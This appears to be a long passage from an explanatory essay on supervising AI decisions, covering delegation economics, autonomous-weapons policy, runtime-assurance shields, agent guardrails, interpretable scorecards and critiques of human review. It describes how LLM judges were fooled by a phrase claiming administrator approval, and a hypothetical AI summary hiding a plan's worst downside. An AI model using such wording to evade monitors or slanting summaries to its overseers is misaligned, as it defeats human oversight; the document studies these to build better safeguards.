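Some sceptics object that any planner good enough to be useful would be capable enough to be dangerous. Drexler accepts that a highly capable model could fill any of the roles, including the planner's. Separating the roles is supposed to provide the protection, since a harmful plan must get past the critics and the people, and then work through agents with small budgets.

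Open agency also partly addresses Yudkowsky's point about checking. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection, so the people in charge don't have to take it on trust. But they also give up any excellent plan that nobody can explain to them, which might be a large loss in drug development.

### How a better machine can make people try less

All these arguments assume that the person in charge will do the work. The economists Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) drop that assumption in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They model who should have the final say when that choice affects how hard the person works.

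A company has to pick one of several projects, and at first nobody knows what each is worth. The company's best project is worth B to the company and βb to the manager. The manager's favourite is worth b to the manager but only αB to the company. α and β, both above 0 and at most 1, measure how closely the company's and the manager's interests agree. Some projects are bad enough that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

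The machine identifies the value of every project with probability E, without effort. The manager does so with probability e, but a higher e takes more effort. The company first decides who has authority, and the manager then decides how hard to work. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings, and the other makes the choice.

If the manager has authority, the company's expected payoff is

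eαB + (1 − e)EB

The manager picks their own favourite if they have done the research, and otherwise takes the machine's suggestion if there is one. If the machine has authority, the payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Now the company gets its best project whenever the machine finds it, and the manager's research matters only when the machine comes up empty.

Suppose B and b both equal 1 and effort e reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2. A manager in charge gains 1 by finding their favourite project, but would have got β anyway if the machine had found something, so they choose e = 1 − βE. When the machine is in charge, the manager's work is wasted whenever the machine succeeds, so they choose e = 1 − E. Since β is at most 1, the manager works at least as hard when in charge. In both cases the manager works less when the machine is more reliable, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep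 at the wheel.

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the equations give these results:

| Machine's success rate (E) | Effort, manager in charge | Company's payoff, manager in charge | Effort, machine in charge | Company's payoff, machine in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

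The company should leave the manager in charge until E reaches 87.5%, and then give the machine authority. That threshold depends on how closely the manager's interests match the company's. If α is 0.6, the machine should have authority however weak it is, because the manager's extra effort mostly goes into finding projects that suit the manager.

In this example, a machine that succeeds half the time leaves the company worse off than having no machine, whoever is in charge, because it does too little to make up for the work the manager stops doing. The machine has to succeed about 89% of the time to be worth having. Athey and colleagues conclude that if people's effort responds strongly to the machine's quality, a company may sensibly choose a less reliable machine than it could get. It might even want what they call an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the manager dislikes so much that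 they do their own research to avoid them.

These results are purely theoretical, and they depend on how the manager's effort responds. If the manager worked equally hard in every case, the machine should always have authority unless α were exactly 1, when the choice would make no difference. In the basic model, the machine either finds the company's best project or finds nothing, so it never recommends a bad project by mistake, whereas the accounts agent's 50 bad suggestions look just like the other 950. Athey and colleagues also consider a biased machine that sometimes recommends a worse project, but none of its recommendations is worse than doing nothing. If the analysis included a $400,000 payment to a fraudster, the manager's own research would be more valuable, and the case for keeping the manager in charge would probably be stronger.

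### Slow decisions, hidden options and inconsistent managers

An organisation with a human executive can't decide faster than that person does. The finance manager's 29 seconds per invoice aren't long enough to form an independent view. The manager could give broader orders, such as telling the agent to pay every invoice under $500 from 30 named suppliers, and decide the rest personally. The manager would still be making the decision about those invoices, but only once and in advance, so nobody would consider each one individually. As the orders get broader, the manager is increasingly writing rules for a model that acts by itself.

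An adviser also controls which options the person sees. The forum post *Tools versus agents*, an early reply to Karnofsky, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill everybody, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first plan if the AI's summary made the deaths clear. But Gwern credits the philosopher Stuart Armstrong with the point that a summary may leave out the downside that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light.

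This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose the adviser compares 40 suppliers on price and shows the manager the three cheapest, all of which are habitually late. The manager can reject all three but can't choose a punctual supplier that isn't on the list. Karnofsky's tool would also display other high-scoring options, but they would be scored on the same measure, so they may share the same fault.

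Drexler's several planners would help if they used different measures. The manager could also write down a first choice before seeing the advice, or ask to see a few of the 37 suppliers the adviser left out, picked at random. These precautions take time, which makes the speed problem worse, so they are easier to justify for a three-year contract than for a box of printer paper.

Two executives may also treat the same case differently. One finance manager might pay a new supplier at once, while a colleague given the same advice waits for another document. In the Athey model, these managers have different values of α. Such inconsistency is more serious for defendants, when some judges override risk scores more readily than others.

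Written criteria can narrow the gap, and an organisation can measure what remains by giving the same sample of cases to two people who don't consult each other. Some inconsistency is also useful, because a dozen managers are less likely to all make the same mistake. If a company uses one model everywhere, a fault like the double-charged fees in the simulated bank will affect every part of the business. That is a good reason to tolerate some variation in purchasing, but it doesn't justify jailing a defendant because of which judge was sitting that day.

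### Who gives the order to attack

Military command already works this way, at least in principle. Staff officers gather information and propose plans, and a commander gives the order. Governments now have to decide whether a human should still give the order when AI does the staff work and some weapons can choose their own targets.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last updated in 2023. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an annotated version from the think tank CNAS (2023), the update kept this wording, which has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't explain what "appropriate levels" means. The phrase doesn't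 clearly require a human executive, because a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area, knowing what it is likely to attack, has exercised some judgment without choosing any of the targets.

Sometimes a person is in charge only because the rules require it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that can act fully autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. These weapons already contain the "execute" step that Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out, so a policy change could activate it.

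Speed is the main argument for allowing more autonomy. If a missile is seconds from a ship, doing nothing is no longer the safe default, and a commander who insists on ordering each interception may lose the crew. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's directive treats some defensive weapons of this kind separately. These include weapons that defend platforms with people on board, and operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones by attacking "materiel targets" (equipment). An operator supervising such a weapon is a monitor and has to step in to stop it.

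This reasoning is much weaker for planned attacks, where a mistake can kill civilians and there is usually more time to check. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control. AI is taking on a larger role in identifying and recommending targets, and it leaves people less time to intervene. Even a commander who gives every order may be choosing from a list of targets that someone else's software generated.

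The American rules are also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, with one stated aim being to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego objected that weakening commanders' ability to exercise judgment would be risky, and demanded to know how the Pentagon would protect troops and civilians. Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would write requirements for human judgment into law. A law would be harder to reverse than a directive that the Pentagon must now review every year. Michael Horowitz, the former official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the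 military to prioritise reliability, but he thought Congress could usefully legislate to keep people at the centre of decisions to use force.

The case for a human executive is about as strong as it can be for nuclear weapons, because a mistaken launch could kill millions and nobody could undo it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. Their statement was a political commitment without inspections to verify it, and it covers only the final decision. If a model misinterpreted radar data as an attack, a president could still believe the false alarm and personally order a launch.

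Gwern's argument about competition is especially strong for armies, since no country wants to be the only one whose weapons need human approval. An international agreement could in principle remove that disadvantage. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries did not commit to binding rules. The convention that hosts the talks works by consensus, so any one of the three opponents could block a treaty there.

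## The case for fixed rules and readable decision layers

A rule that blocks a second payment against the same invoice number works as well on the last invoice of the day as on the first, and it takes milliseconds where a finance manager takes minutes. Before switching it on, the company can read the rule and test it on last year's invoices. But the main argument for rule-based supervisors is that they can give guarantees no trained model can.

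Tests of a learned model can reveal faults, but they can't show that none remain. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* about the usual ways of making models safer, such as better training data and detectors for unfamiliar inputs. A limit outside the model can block an action regardless of the model's faults. If the bank connection refuses every transfer above $10,000, the agent can't send $400,000 to a fraudster in one payment, whether it misread the invoice, was tricked or has an undiscovered fault. The company can be sure of this without knowing the agent's error rate, and the limit still holds after the company replaces the agent with a newer one.

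Fixed rules give narrow guarantees. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that guardrails can offer broad coverage with weak enforcement, or strong enforcement with limited scope. An instruction to be careful with money applies to every kind of spending mistake but doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid any of them. A $10,000 payment limit always stops larger payments, but it lets through a fraudulent bill for $9,000.

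### A simple controller behind a complex one

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The rescue opens *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), a tutorial on software that overrides a controller when it is about to do something unsafe. Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot, but its design doesn't depend on how the pilot makes decisions, so engineers can put the same kind of system around a neural network.

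A common rule-based supervisor is the Simplex architecture, which engineers have used in pacemakers and avionics. *S3A* (2012) sums up its idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". An untrusted main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the action could make the system unsafe and, if so, hands control to a much simpler fallback controller that engineers have proved safe. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable again.

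The switch has to come early enough for the fallback to work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which break no safety limit now, and recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no fallback could stop the car in time. A monitor that only checked for collisions would raise no alarm.

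For a car heading straight at a wall, the recoverable states are those in which it still has room to stop, and school physics is enough to work them out. A car moving at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres.

The monitor has to switch before the car is 25 metres away, because it only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the main controller could accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the car might be 2 metres closer and moving at 20.3 metres per second, and it would need almost 26 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the car is about 28 metres away. Designers often set the margin this way, using the fastest rate at which the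 system can change and the time between checks.

Nobody can list in advance every state from which a jet flying over mountains can recover, so Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the F-16 would take if it started its one escape manoeuvre now. It begins the manoeuvre when that path meets the terrain plus a buffer. The designers didn't want it to take over from pilots who were about to pull up anyway. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it acted within the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

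The proof of safety covers only the monitor and the fallback, so it doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after every update. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system is running can replace the advance proof that the fallback is safe, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16s and sometimes give unsafe commands, yet the aircraft provably never collide.

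Such proofs apply to equations that describe the system, and the real system may behave differently. If the road is icy and the brakes work half as well as the engineers assumed, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a switch at 28 metres comes too late. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using runtime assurance to supplement some confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

Fixed rules are easier to apply in an accounts department than in cars or aircraft. An invoice can be held at almost any time without harm, so a rule can safely block a payment as late as the moment the agent proposes it. Cars and aircraft cannot be put on hold this way, and a badly chosen fallback can itself cause an accident.

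### Shields that plan ahead

Engineers don't always have to work out the switching condition by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), software derives the supervisor, called a shield, from a written safety rule and a rough description of the environment. In one example, a learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank and is trained to use as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

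The software first turns the safety rule into an automaton, a diagram of states and the moves between them. The states record the history needed to check the rule, such as "the valve opened one second ago", and an error state represents a breach. The software also uses the simplified model of the tank, in which between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. This model leaves out energy because the safety rule doesn't depend on it.

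Combining the two gives a game with 602 states, in which the controller chooses the valve position and an imaginary opponent chooses how much water flows. The software works backwards from the error state. It discards every state from which the opponent can force a breach or a move into an already discarded state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until there are no more states to discard. From the remaining states, the controller can always avoid a breach. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

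For the tank, this means the controller can't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres while none flows out. At 94 litres, that would fill the tank to its limit, even though the level is below the limit when the valve opens. The lower limit works the same way. Closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

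A shield can sit before the controller and give it a list of safe actions, or after it and replace unsafe ones. The second arrangement works even if the controller can't be retrained. In both, the controller can experiment from the start of training without making the tank overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a breach in the simplified model. But if the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the proof no longer applies and the tank may overflow.

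This calculation becomes impractical for large environments, because the software has to analyse every reachable state. AEGIS, a method from Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, produces much simpler shields. The one for a small drone fits in a few lines. From the drone's tilt η and its rate of rotation ω, it calculates a safe command:

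κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the neural network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. With a tilt of 0.5 and a rotation of 0.2, κ is about −0.5, so the shield would replace a command of 0.3 but allow one of −0.2. An earlier method, VRL, evaluates a 15-term polynomial to determine when to intervene.

Shi and colleagues tested both methods on eight simulated systems, including the drone, self-driving cars and a pole balanced on a cart. They ran each system 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time. The averages were:

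| | No shield | VRL | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations per 1,000 runs | 79 | 0 | 0 |
| Added running time | none | 2.76 seconds | 1.28 seconds |
| Added memory | none | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions per 1,000 runs | none | 473 | 313 |

The AEGIS shields intervened about once every 16,000 steps, but the systems took longer to settle into a steady state with a shield: 23.6 steps on average, compared with 13.3 without one.

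The zero in the AEGIS column is also weaker evidence than a proof. The software verifies that the formula for κ is safe when it controls the system alone, but it chooses the threshold of 0.59 by trying values in simulation and counting violations and interventions. No violations in 1,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Even 0.3% would be a large improvement on 7.9%, but an engineer who needs a guarantee for the whole arrangement would have to prove that the threshold is safe too.

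### Guards on an agent's actions

An agent that sends email and makes payments affects the world only through tool calls, so software can inspect each call before carrying it out, even though the agent has no equation of motion. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing these checks as rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob. The user means their son, but the assistant might pick a colleague with the same name. Before each transfer, a rule can check whether the recipient is on a list of family members and ask the user to confirm if not. The other possible responses are to stop the assistant, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last gives the decision back to the model, so it can't offer the same assurance as stopping.

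In tests on household-robot tasks, an agent without rules completed 79% of the dangerous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. With 12 rules, it completed none of the dangerous tasks in any of ten hazard categories. One rule, which forbids pouring liquid on anything not listed as safe to get wet, covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. The agent's success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. Rules also prevented the failure in all eight driving scenarios that had led to a traffic violation or left the car stuck.

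Results for a coding agent were less clear-cut. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs that the agent tried to run (91%), excluding two risk categories in which its code turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. Checking a program took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent took 25 seconds on average to do a task.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks that the tests covered. The results therefore show that rules can stop foreseen hazards quickly and with little disruption to other work, but they provide little evidence about hazards nobody foresaw.

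Many organisations already have rules written in ordinary language. A laboratory's safety manual may forbid mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (the active ingredient in bleach), but a robot's control software can't use the manual's sentence directly. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate such sentences into a form with six fields. For this rule, the fields give the type of hazard (incompatible chemicals), the two substances, the actions to check (pouring, transferring and mixing), the condition (the receiving container must not already hold an incompatible substance), the severity (high) and the response (block). Ordinary software then turns the form into a monitor that, before each action, compares the robot's plan with a record of what every container holds.

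The learned model runs before the robot starts, and fixed code makes the decisions afterwards. A chemist can read and correct the completed forms once, which is far less work than approving every movement of the robot. The researchers built their own collection from only 203 rules.

Yang and colleagues replayed 70 dangerous scenarios in simulation. Monitors built from the model's translations caught 41, compared with 7 when there was no safety layer. Monitors built from correct, human-checked translations caught 54. The difference of 13 is due to translation errors, which a chemist reading the forms might have found. The other 16 scenarios needed kinds of monitor that the system doesn't have, such as one that tracks heat-releasing reactions.

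In another test, the rules came from sources that the model hadn't seen in training. Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of cases, compared with 39.5% when a similar language model without the special training translated the rules. Wrongful interventions were also less frequent, at 6.2% compared with 11.3%. On ordinary laboratory tasks, the monitors intervened at most 0.5% of the time and didn't reduce the robot's success. All these tests used a simulator that keeps a perfect record of what is in each container. A real laboratory would have to maintain that record itself, and a monitor can't detect a chemical, such as bleach, that is missing from it.

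### Which rules software can enforce exactly

Some rules are much easier to check than others, as a simple office assistant shows. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules:

- It must never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- It must never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
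- It must send nothing more after the user revokes its access.

To enforce the daily cap, a gate between the assistant and the bank keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent a supplier $700 today. The gate adds the next proposed payment to the total, so it allows $300 and blocks $301. It needs only the amount, the recipient and a clock that the assistant can't change. To enforce revocation, the gate only needs to record whether the user has withdrawn access. Neither rule requires interpretation, so the gate can apply both correctly every time.

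Half of the email rule is just as simple, because the gate can look up the recipient on the list. For the other half, the gate has to determine whether a message contains personal data. A search for names and account numbers would miss "the woman in room 12 has tested positive", which might identify a patient to anyone who works on the ward. Whether it does depends on what the reader already knows, which a list of patterns can't capture. The gate therefore has to rely on a judge, typically another language model, that will sometimes miss personal data and sometimes flag messages that contain none.

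People can also deceive a judge through the wording of a request. Ray added a short phrase to requests that broke the rules, suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. For 8 of 11 language models acting as judges, the share of violations they missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The same phrase in a payment request would not affect the daily cap, because the gate checks only the amount, the recipient and the date.

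The company could make the email rule exact by blocking all email to people who aren't on the list, but this would also block a harmless reply to a new customer. Exact rules often come from simplifying in this way, and for each one the company has to decide how many good actions it will give up for certainty.

A gate can't enforce some rules, even with perfect information. Ray's first theorem concerns gates that must decide before an irreversible action. Perfect enforcement means stopping every breach without ever interfering with an agent that is following the rule. Such a gate can do this if and only if every breach becomes apparent at a definite step and the gate can recognise that step from the actions so far and the facts available to it. It enforces the rule by following the sequence of actions and refusing any action that would complete a breach.

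The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. If an agent pays a supplier and doesn't send the confirmation that day, it could still send it tomorrow or next month, so the rule is never definitely broken. A gate that allows the payment can't take the money back if the agent never confirms it, while a gate that blocks the payment also stops an agent that was going to confirm. The proof of the theorem generalises this dilemma. When no step definitely breaks a rule, every action leading towards a breach could still turn out to be acceptable, so a gate that never blocks acceptable behaviour has to allow all of those actions.

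A small change makes the rule enforceable. If the agent may not make a second payment until it has confirmed the first, the gate can detect a breach when the agent attempts the second payment, and block it. The new rule is weaker because one payment may stay unconfirmed forever, but the company knows there will never be more than one. The company can probably turn many vague duties into enforceable rules by stating what the agent may not do until it has fulfilled the duty.

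Ray also examines how far a company can check its rules before using them. A basic check is whether a rule can ever block anything, because a rule that can't is probably a mistake. If the language for writing rules allows two counters that can go up and down and be compared with zero, no program can answer this question in every case. If the counters only go up, and each rule compares a single counter with a fixed number, a program can always answer it. Spending caps and revocation fit within these limits. A company that wants to test its rules thoroughly in advance therefore has a reason to choose a less expressive language.

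### Decisions that people can read

Many decisions depend on weighing several facts, none of which justifies a block on its own. A learned model extracts these facts from an invoice or a scan, and an interpretable decision layer weighs them in a form people can read.

One form is the scorecard. For the accounts department, it might look like this:

| Fact about the invoice | Points |
|---|---|
| The supplier's bank account changed in the past month | 3 |
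| This is the supplier's first invoice | 2 |
| The amount is more than 10% above the purchase order | 2 |
| There is no delivery note | 1 |

The department pays invoices that score 2 or less and holds the rest for a clerk. If the delivery note is missing, an established supplier still gets paid, but a new one has to wait. The scorecard's four yes-or-no facts make 16 combinations, of which four lead to payment and twelve to a hold. The finance manager can look at all 16 before the system goes live and change the points if any result seems wrong. Nobody can check every combination this way with a neural network that reads the whole invoice and returns a single probability.

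A rule list is a series of "if" statements that software checks in order. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). It predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone can see what the list uses and ignores, and can object to it. A defendant might reasonably ask, for example, why a court should count his sex against him.

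Rudin criticizes the common practice of using an opaque model for a serious decision and adding a second model to explain it. She argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the opaque model, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person reading it can't tell which. With a scorecard, the explanation is the calculation that produced the decision, so it can't misdescribe how the decision was made.

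Rudin also points out that people find it hard to combine an opaque score with what they know themselves. A judge who wants to add to a high risk score because the current charge is serious has to know whether the score already includes the charge, to avoid counting it twice. Mistakes in the data are also harder to find than on a four-line scorecard, which a prisoner could check himself. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, and Rudin describes a prisoner who was refused parole after an error in one of them.

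Rudin wants to replace the opaque model altogether, which goes further than adding a readable layer. This is realistic for courts and lenders, whose data already consist of meaningful facts such as age and past debts, and she disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate there. The credit agency SCHUFA, for example, could have given the rejected borrower a scorecard. A hospital scan, however, consists of millions of pixels, and no short list of rules can turn them directly into a diagnosis.

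Concept bottleneck models are a compromise for such cases. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described them in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with knee X-rays as one example. A neural network first estimates features of the X-ray that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a second step calculates the arthritis grade from those estimates alone. If the network reports a bone spur that isn't there, the radiologist can correct that entry and the model recalculates the grade.

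The second step is readable only if its designers keep it simple, for example by using a weighted sum. The first step is still a learned model and can be wrong. In the accounts department, the agent might miss a change to a supplier's bank account. The scorecard would add up the points correctly, and the payment would go to a fraudster. But the clerk no longer has to guess why the agent approved the payment, because the card shows "bank account changed: no" and the clerk can compare that line with the supplier's file.

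## The case against relying on supervisors

The break-even condition for supervision assumes that the model's error rate and the supervisor's catch rate are fixed. Critics dispute both assumptions. Some argue that the promise of supervision encourages organisations to adopt worse models. Others argue that reviewers catch fewer errors as they tire, lose practice or start to fear blame. Most of this criticism applies to human supervisors, since fatigue and fear of blame don't affect rules such as payment limits.

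### How oversight rules let in bad systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that officials can oversee an algorithm effectively. Green concludes from the research that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can therefore do harm. A government can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, without fixing the faults.

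In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard the appeal of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced with the help of a COMPAS risk score. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, but the court allowed judges to use the scores, provided that the scores didn't determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about their limits. This safeguard depended on judges giving the right weight to a secret calculation, and no one had to show that judges could do this. Green also discusses Detroit, where the police chief said in 2020 that face recognition software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if used by itself. The department kept the software, citing its rule that staff must check the matches.

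In the error formula, this means e depends on the supervisor. Suppose the accounts department would not run an agent unsupervised until its error rate fell to 2%, or 20 wrong payments a day. Because it has a clerk, it accepts today's agent, which makes 50 errors a day, and expects the clerk to catch 80% of them and let 10 through. If the clerk catches only half, 25 wrong payments go out every day, more than if the department had waited for the better agent.

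Officials who supervise a flawed model poorly can still make fewer mistakes than officials working alone. If officials get 100 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong on their own and 80 wrong with the model, withdrawing it adds 20 mistakes, even if they are bad at spotting its errors. Some officials do spot them, as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did when the model's score was too low.

Green's own proposal leaves room for such cases. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval. Depending on the decision, it might be best to automate it fully or leave it to people.

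The evidence would be hard to get. The Allegheny data exist only because a tool already in use happened to malfunction, and a new tool has no comparable data. An agency could give officials old cases whose outcomes it knows, add some deliberately wrong scores, and count how many the officials correct. That would be far better than nothing, though officials may take more care in a test than in their everyday work.

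American policy has mostly moved in the direction Green warned about. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to new state legislation.

### Blaming the nearest person

When a supervised system fails, people tend to blame the supervisor. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it.

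Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator for the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet the clogged pipe that set off the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and the managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

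Elish claims only that the blame was out of proportion to the operators' control, not that they did nothing wrong. The accident also counts against human supervision because the operators overrode a working safety system, which is a false block in the error formula.

Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, was facing possible criminal charges when Elish wrote. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

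Defenders of human review can point out that investigators found the driver had been looking at her phone. Some operators do neglect their work, and a company that never blames anyone loses the accountability that a reviewer is supposed to provide. A fair rule would be to blame reviewers only for errors they had the time, information and authority to stop. For example, a clerk could reasonably be blamed for paying a fraudulent invoice after three minutes with the delivery notes, but not after ten seconds with the agent's summary. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe reviewers without time, evidence or authority as nominal oversight. Employing such reviewers gives an organisation someone to blame but very little protection.

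### The legal risk of disagreeing with a machine

Doctors who use AI are a test of Elish's idea because they can be sued. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital system that adopted it or the regulators. The article's main evidence is an experiment with mock jurors that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

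More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed something on a scan and faced a lawsuit. In one case the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results:

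| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |

A radiologist who missed a bleed was about 30% more likely to lose in court if an AI had flagged it than if no AI had been used. In the cancer case, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that many people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, which would explain why jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist once they knew the AI's error rate.

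In every version of the story, the radiologist is wrong and a patient suffers, so the experiment can't show what happens to a doctor who rightly ignores a false alarm. In that case, though, there would be no injury to sue over. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that look healthy to the radiologist, and one of them contains a bleed. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 flags, 99 patients avoid an unnecessary test and one may sue, with the AI's warning as evidence. Ordering a follow-up test for all 100 removes that risk for the radiologist. But rejecting false alarms is one of the main reasons for having a radiologist review the AI's output, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the share of false alarms they reject towards zero.

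Doctors have most to gain from acting on every suspicious finding, whether they or the AI flagged it. Even when the AI flags nothing, a radiologist who suspects a problem is safer ordering a test. Bernstein therefore worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

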